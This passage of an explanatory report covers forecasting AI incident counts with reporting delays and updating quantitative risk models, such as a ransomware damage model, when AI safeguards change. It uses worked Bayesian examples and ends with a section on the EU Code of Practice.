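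That ratio is available by the end of May. If April had 80 claims and the old delays still applied, 24 should have arrived in May instead of 10. If claims are independent, a count of 10 or fewer would happen by chance about once in 900 times.

The pattern in the table also suggests a cause. If only claims from April onwards arrive faster, the reform is a likely explanation. If many claims from February and March had also suddenly arrived in April, the insurer would have been clearing a backlog.

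Another remedy is to refit the growth factors on recent months only. These are the projections for the newest month, whose true total is always 50:

| End of | Factors from all old data | Factors from last three months available | Factors from latest month available |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| May | 80 | 75 | 62.5 |
| June | 80 | 66 | 50 |
| July | 80 | 56 | 50 |
| August | 80 | 50 | 50 |

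The shortest period adapts fastest, but it relies on very few claims. Salas compared the two approaches for Mexico's 32 states, using either all past delay patterns or only the latest 20. The largest error in the reproduction number was 0.37 with all the patterns and over 0.7 with only the recent ones. Keeping old data can therefore work better than using recent data alone if delays have not changed much.

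Forecasters can also score their old nowcasts once the counts are complete. Each nowcast has to be based on the data available at the time, which was not the case in the hackathon team's back-tests. Stoner and colleagues ran a rolling test of this kind, nowcasting repeatedly from the data that would have been available on each date. In the insurance example, nowcasts of 80 for April, May and June would all be 60% too high. Random errors would go in both directions, so three large errors in the same direction suggest the method is out of date.

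A nowcast should give an interval as well as a single number, and the interval score measures both its width and its accuracy. For a 95% interval it is:

*interval score = width + 40 × distance by which the actual count falls outside*

Lower scores are better. If the actual count is 50, an interval from 60 to 100 scores 440, which is 40 for its width plus 40 × 10 for missing the count by 10. Intervals from 30 to 110 and from 40 to 62 both contain the count, so their scores are just their widths, 80 and 22. The Hub's evaluations used a weighted combination of such scores.

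Forecasts of April's total can't be scored until the end of June, when the count is complete. Forecasters can learn sooner by scoring their predictions of the next reports to arrive instead of the final total. In May, the insurer expected 24 more April claims and got 10, so it could see a large miss a month before the final count.

### What does not carry over to AI

AI incidents are far too rare for most of these methods. Salas thought his method worked best with more than 2,600 cases in 90 days, but the AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,700 entries in total by September 2026. If the insurance example had a tenth as many claims, 4 would arrive in April and 1 in May, compared with 2.4 expected in May under the old delays. Even if the delays had not changed, one claim or none would arrive in May 31% of the time, so the best check would reveal almost nothing. A forecaster would have to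 learn about a change in reporting from the database's editors, as Overton and colleagues did from their data teams.

Infections cause further infections, which also helps COVID-19 models because even noisy weekly counts contain information about later ones. One robotaxi crash does not cause another, so a fall in last month's crashes does not by itself lower this month's.

AI incidents have no stable case definition. A laboratory test determines whether someone has COVID-19, although Lopez and colleagues note that the definition of a reported case varied over time and between states. For AI incidents, an editor judges what counts. Lison and colleagues point out that a constant share of unreported cases does not distort the trend, while a sudden change in that share causes a large but temporary error. For AI, the definition and the effort to find incidents keep changing, so such errors can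 recur.

The delay equation is the hardest part to transfer, because many AI harms have no known incubation time. Epidemiologists can estimate the time from infection to death from patients whose dates they know. A driverless car crashes within moments of a mistake, so the equation for crashes needs only the reporting delay. But a chatbot may affect a user over weeks or months, and often nobody can say which conversation began the harm.

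Suppose a new safeguard immediately halves the number of harmful conversations and every resulting incident is recorded as soon as it happens, but incidents have not fallen three months later. If harm follows a conversation within a month, the safeguard has failed to prevent it. But if harm takes six months to appear, the safeguard could not have lowered the count yet, even if it works perfectly.

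## Updating a quantitative risk model when safeguards change

Incident counts can take months to reflect a safeguard, but forecasters often have other evidence sooner, such as test results. A quantitative risk model breaks harm down into factors, so forecasters can use that evidence to update the factor that the safeguard affects and then recalculate the total.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, developed at the research organisation SaferAI. The models cover attackers who use AI, from amateurs sending phishing emails to states engaged in espionage. One concerns ransomware groups of about ten people that break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt files and demand payment.

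### From criminal groups to yearly damage

The ransomware model multiplies four factors:

*damage per year = groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

Without AI, this gives 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attempt has to succeed at every step. Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous one succeeded: 60% for breaking in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for exploring the network, 65% for reaching other machines, 90% for collecting the data, 90% for staying in contact with the infected machines, 85% for sending the data out, and 80% for encrypting the files.

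These baseline figures come from past incidents, reports by police and security companies, surveys of victims, and a good deal of judgement. The researchers settled on 200 attempts a year after considering three estimates: 150 based on the working time of ten people, 350 based on the number of past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group together.

Past incidents are much less help in estimating what AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that reports of AI incidents are still too scarce for this purpose and may not apply to newer models. They used two benchmarks instead: Cybench, with 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to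 a given difficulty.

Nine human experts estimated the probabilities and quantities in the ransomware model, and language models playing five different experts did the same for all nine models. For the ransomware model, the humans' and language models' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the language models' did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

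Here are the language models' most likely values, multiplied in the same simple way as the baseline:

| Factor | Without AI | With the strongest AI of October 2025 | With AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
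| Damage per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $600 million |

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In their simulation for the AI of October 2025, the total ranges from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. The most likely total, $103 million, is close to the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference. The two figures aren't comparable, because the simulated total is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the baseline comes from simple multiplication.

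### Changing the right factor

Different measures enter the model in different places:

| Measure | Factors it changes first |
|---|---|
| Police shut down a ransomware service | Number of groups |
| An AI developer blocks help with hacking | Share of attackers with AI help |
| Companies keep backups offline | Chance of reaching and encrypting all important files |
| More victims refuse to pay | Damage per success |

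The published models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because users could still get around those of the leading models, but they suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since criminals without AI help can still attack:

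*damage with the safeguard = access × damage with AI + (1 − access) × damage without AI*

If a safeguard cuts access from 100% to 50%, the formula gives total damage of 0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 102 = $181 million, a safety multiplier of about 0.7. Scaling the final estimate of $260 million by 0.5 would give $130 million. Even a perfect safeguard would leave $102 million in damage, but scaling the total would give zero.

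A safeguard that covers only one step has a smaller effect. If it removed all of AI's help with breaking in, the chance of success at that step would fall from 66% to 60%, and total damage would fall by only 9%, even if the safeguard blocked every such request in tests.

A safeguard also lowers risk less when attackers have another route to the same goal. An attacker can gain administrator rights by exploiting a software flaw or by copying stored passwords. If each route independently works half the time and the attacker can try both, the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. A safeguard that halves the first route's chance lowers this to 62.5%, which multiplies the overall chance by 0.83 rather than 0.5.

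Scaling the total makes more sense when nobody knows what has changed, which is also when intercept correction is useful for a fitted trend. A forecaster who knows how the safeguard works would ignore that information by scaling the total. Keeping the factors separate also lets the forecaster include changes that happen at the same time. If AI advanced to the level in the last column while the safeguard halved access, damage would be about $350 million, compared with $260 million before either change and $600 million with the AI advance alone.

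### How attackers respond

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. The Lucas critique applies especially to criminals, who have a strong incentive to get around safeguards. A forecaster who changes only one factor in the model when a safeguard changes is assuming that criminals won't try to get around it.

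Ransomware groups adapt. Murray and colleagues cite Cl0p, which used to encrypt files as well as steal them but now increasingly just steals them. Offline backups are little help against theft. After police disrupted the LockBit ransomware service in February 2024, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. A model that simply removed LockBit's attacks would have missed any that moved to other groups, though the rise in the number of groups does not show that attacks increased.

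The model's own assumptions show how much adaptation could matter. To estimate a group's capacity, the researchers assumed that half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days. If a safeguard makes half of the longer attempts fail on the first day, the average drops to about 2.6 days. The group can then make 62% more attempts in the same working time, which cancels most of the benefit:

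| Response to a halved chance of success | Groups | Attempts | Success | Damage per success | Safety multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A fifth of groups give up | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Groups use the time saved for more attempts | 1 | 1.62 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| They also choose victims who lose 25% more | 1 | 1.62 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that more attackers might try when success is more likely, but the models leave this link out. A safeguard that makes success less likely could therefore deter some groups. However, on the researchers' figures, each member of a ransomware group earns roughly $150,000 a year after costs. Halving the number of successes would leave about $65,000, still twice the salary they assume for a cybersecurity professional in Russia, so there would be little reason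 to expect many groups to give up.

Adaptation takes time, so a safeguard may work better in its first months than later. Even complete incident data from those months can overstate the safeguard's lasting effect. A forecast for the following year should allow the multiplier to rise towards 1 unless the developer keeps improving the safeguard.

### Updating on two reports

All these possibilities leave the forecaster with several plausible multipliers. Bayesian updating shows how far incident reports should shift the probabilities among them:

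*new probability = prior probability × chance of the observed count ÷ total of these products for all multipliers*

Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to a multiplier of 1 (no effect), 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.2. Without the safeguard, there would be 20 incidents a month, and 20% of incidents are reported at once. By the end of the first month, two reports have arrived. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the calculation is:

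| Multiplier | Prior probability | Reports expected so far | Chance of exactly two | Prior × chance | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.147 | 0.044 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.271 | 0.108 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.043 | 0.22 |

The two reports barely change the average multiplier, which moves from 0.56 to 0.55. Without the safeguard, four reports would be expected by now, and a count of two is almost equally likely whether the safeguard does nothing or prevents 80% of the harm. Comparing the two reports with all 20 incidents expected without the safeguard would wrongly suggest a 90% fall, because most of those incidents would not have been reported yet.

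Other results would be more informative. Suppose another 30% of incidents are reported a month later, 30% two months later and the last 20% three months later:

| Evidence | Probability of 1 | Probability of 0.5 | Probability of 0.2 | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports by the end of month one | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Five reports by the end of month one | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
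| 15 reports by the end of month three, 30 expected without the safeguard | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 30 incidents once three months are complete, 60 expected | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.50 |

The third row settles the question three months before the data are complete, when only 80% of the first month's incidents, 50% of the second month's and 20% of the third's have been reported. The forecaster only has to reduce the expected count to the number of reports that should have arrived by then. Each row starts from the original prior. Starting the last calculation from the probabilities after month one would count the first reports twice, because the 30 reports already include them.

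The 99.9% is misleadingly high because the forecaster allowed only three multipliers. Observing 30 incidents when 60 were expected is also quite consistent with a multiplier of 0.4 or 0.6. If every value had been about equally plausible at the start, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.7. The forecaster should also include values above 1 if the safeguard could backfire. With only these three values, even 90 incidents against 60 expected would make the forecaster nearly certain that the safeguard had no effect, although harm had probably risen.

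The result also depends on the reporting delay. If only 10% of incidents were now reported immediately, two reports would raise the average multiplier to 0.71 instead of lowering it. A forecaster who considered 10% and 20% equally likely would get 0.62. Finding out whether the database's editors have a backlog could therefore matter more than the two reports.

### Choosing the prior

With so few early reports, the forecast depends mainly on the prior. Tests of the safeguard often provide the most direct evidence, but their results need to be discounted for real conditions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release cover failures that the testers anticipated, whereas deployment brings determined attackers and unexpected uses.

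One way to apply the discount is to break it into parts:

*remaining access = 1 − share of use covered × share blocked in tests × share of blocks that hold in practice*

Suppose a safeguard refuses 80% of requests for hacking help in tests. If 70% of attackers' AI use goes through the protected system, and half of the blocked attackers fail to find a way around the refusal, attackers keep 72% of their access (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.72). In the ransomware model, that would lower yearly damage from $260 million to about $216 million, a 17% reduction, which is much smaller than the 80% refusal rate.

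The share of blocks that hold in practice is the least certain part of the estimate. If it could be anywhere from 25% to 90%, remaining access would range from 0.86 to 0.50. Running thousands more test prompts would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the difference between test users and real attackers. As with ChatGPT's safety scores, the forecaster also has to judge whether the requests that get through are as dangerous as those the safeguard blocks.

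A staged rollout tests the safeguard under real conditions. It works well for driverless cars, because each car stays in its assigned group. An attacker whose account has the new safeguard can open or wait for an account without it, so incidents may move to the unprotected group and make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning whole organisations to each group rather than individual accounts, though attackers may still switch to another company's system.

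Forecasters can use the record of past safeguards to estimate how often similar ones fall short. If three of ten comparable safeguards had no effect, four halved the harm and three cut it by 80%, those shares would give the prior in the example. But companies are more likely to publish their successes, so the true share of failures may be higher. The record should therefore include safeguards that companies quietly replaced.

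### When no incidents occur

Reports of serious harm may be so rare that none arrive. The rule of three then gives a quick upper limit for the incident rate. If no incident occurs in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, because a rate that high would produce no incidents only about 5% of the time.

If Anthropic did a second batch of 141,006 test runs and found no breaches, the upper limit on the breach rate would be 3 in 141,006, the same as the rate in the first batch.

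For a safety multiplier, the limit is:

*upper limit = 3 ÷ reports expected by now without the safeguard*

In the example with four expected reports, receiving none would put the upper limit on the multiplier at 0.75. With fewer than three expected reports, the limit is above 1, so an absence of reports cannot rule out that the safeguard does nothing. For an event expected once every ten years, ruling that out would take 30 years without a report.

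Incomplete detection raises the limit further. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If monitors elsewhere detected only the remaining 61.7% of incidents, a forecaster relying on them would have to replace the 3 in the limit with about 4.9.

Bayesian methods can make the limit look tighter without new evidence. With the Jeffreys prior, a widely used starting distribution, the upper limit after *n* clean runs is about 1.9 ÷ *n*. A company could then claim the same safety with 36% fewer runs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving.

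### Planning for the worst plausible prior

The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues showed that using an old system's record as the prior for an improved version can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse.

Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 100 runs or 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who uses this prior for the new system, then sees 1,000 runs without a failure, can practically rule out the higher rate. The estimate becomes 1 failure in 10,000 runs. But suppose the new safeguards would have reduced the higher rate to 1 in 1,000. Failures this rare are harder to detect, with a 37% chance that none would appear in 1,000 runs. Taking this into account, the estimate should be 3.6 failures in 10,000 runs.

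Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this problem by requiring only the parts of a prior that the forecaster can justify. For example, a forecaster might be 90% confident that an agent causes at most one breach in 100,000 runs, but have no basis for dividing the remaining 10% among higher breach rates. The forecaster then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the worst result.

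In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate has only two possible values. In this example, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability, and with 10% probability it is whatever value raises the expected rate the most. Before any runs, that value is certain failure, so the expected rate could be as high as 1 in 10. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that value is about 1 in 950, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would add less to the expected rate. The expected rate is then at most 1 in 20,000.

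The same 1,000 runs are much weaker evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. They raise the forecaster's confidence only from 90% to 91%, because the worst alternative is a rate just above that limit, which would probably cause no breach in 1,000 runs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that no single prior is the worst case for every question, so a forecaster has to choose the question before choosing a prior.

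A developer can use such limits to decide how quickly to expand access. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with little exposure and expands as evidence of safe operation accumulates. In the example, an expected rate of at most 1 in 20,000 means the next 1,000 runs have no more than a 5% chance of a breach. If those runs also have no breaches, the limit falls and the next stage can be larger. The calculation assumes that later runs resemble earlier ones, so the developer has to start again with a smaller stage after giving agents new tools or access.

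### Duties under the EU Code of Practice

Updating a risk assessment can help developers of the most powerful general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can meet those duties. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards work.

Signatories must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report covers the risk analysis, safeguards, outside evaluations and any material changes in the risks. Georgetown University's CSET says the full risk process applies before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

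The law firm BCLP lists incident-reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for the most severe cases. A report filed that quickly will often come before anyone knows whether a safeguard failed or someone bypassed it. The company can use the report to lower its confidence in the safeguard at once, then revise the estimate after the investigation.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and keep risk below it. How much they assume a safeguard reduces risk can therefore determine whether they may release an AI model. Suppose a company set a limit of $200 million in yearly ransomware damage. If it assumed that its safeguard halved attackers' access, the estimated damage would be $181 million, and it could release the model. With the discounted estimate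 of 0.72 for remaining access, the estimated damage would be $216 million, which is above the limit.

### When to credit a safeguard

A forecaster who waits for complete data in effect assumes a multiplier of 1, which has a probability of only 0.23 in the example with two early reports. That forecaster would predict 20 incidents a month when the best estimate was 11. Companies and governments might then spend money on a problem that the safeguard had largely solved, and developers would get no credit for safeguards until long after paying for them.

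The case for waiting to update the model is strongest when the evidence comes from the developer's own tests, or when attackers have not yet had time to adapt. Crediting a safeguard that doesn't work can also do much more harm than making a forecast that is too pessimistic, especially if it allows a company to increase use.

How hard it is to reverse the decision matters a great deal. Suppose that a developer can double a model's exposure by lifting a cap on its use, and values the extra use as much as preventing 12 incidents a month. Without the safeguard, the extra use would cause 20 incidents a month. After the two early reports, the developer faces these possibilities:

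| Multiplier | Probability | Extra incidents per month | Net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 20 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 10 | +2 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 4 | +8 |

The average benefit is about 1.1 a month, so lifting the cap looks worthwhile. But after three months, the developer will know almost for certain which row is true. Over a year, the expected benefits are:

| Decision | Expected benefit over a year |
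|---|---|
| Lift the cap now and never restore it | 13 |
| Wait three months, then lift it only if the safeguard works | 26 |
| Lift it now and restore it after three months if the safeguard fails | 29 |

A developer that can restore the cap should therefore lift it early, but if the decision is permanent, waiting is worth twice as much as acting now. Limits on an online service are usually easy to restore, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Waiting would also be better if a few of the extra incidents could be catastrophic, because restoring the cap would not undo them.

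A forecaster who has to give a single multiplier can also consider how much harm each kind of error would do. If forecasts that are too low and too high do equal harm per incident of error, the best choice is the median, which is 0.5 here. With the same probabilities, the best choice jumps to 1 once underestimates do more than about 3.4 times as much harm as overestimates. Forecasters should therefore publish the probabilities alongside the chosen multiplier, so that a hospital planning its cyber defences and a regulator judging a release can each weigh the two errors for themselves.
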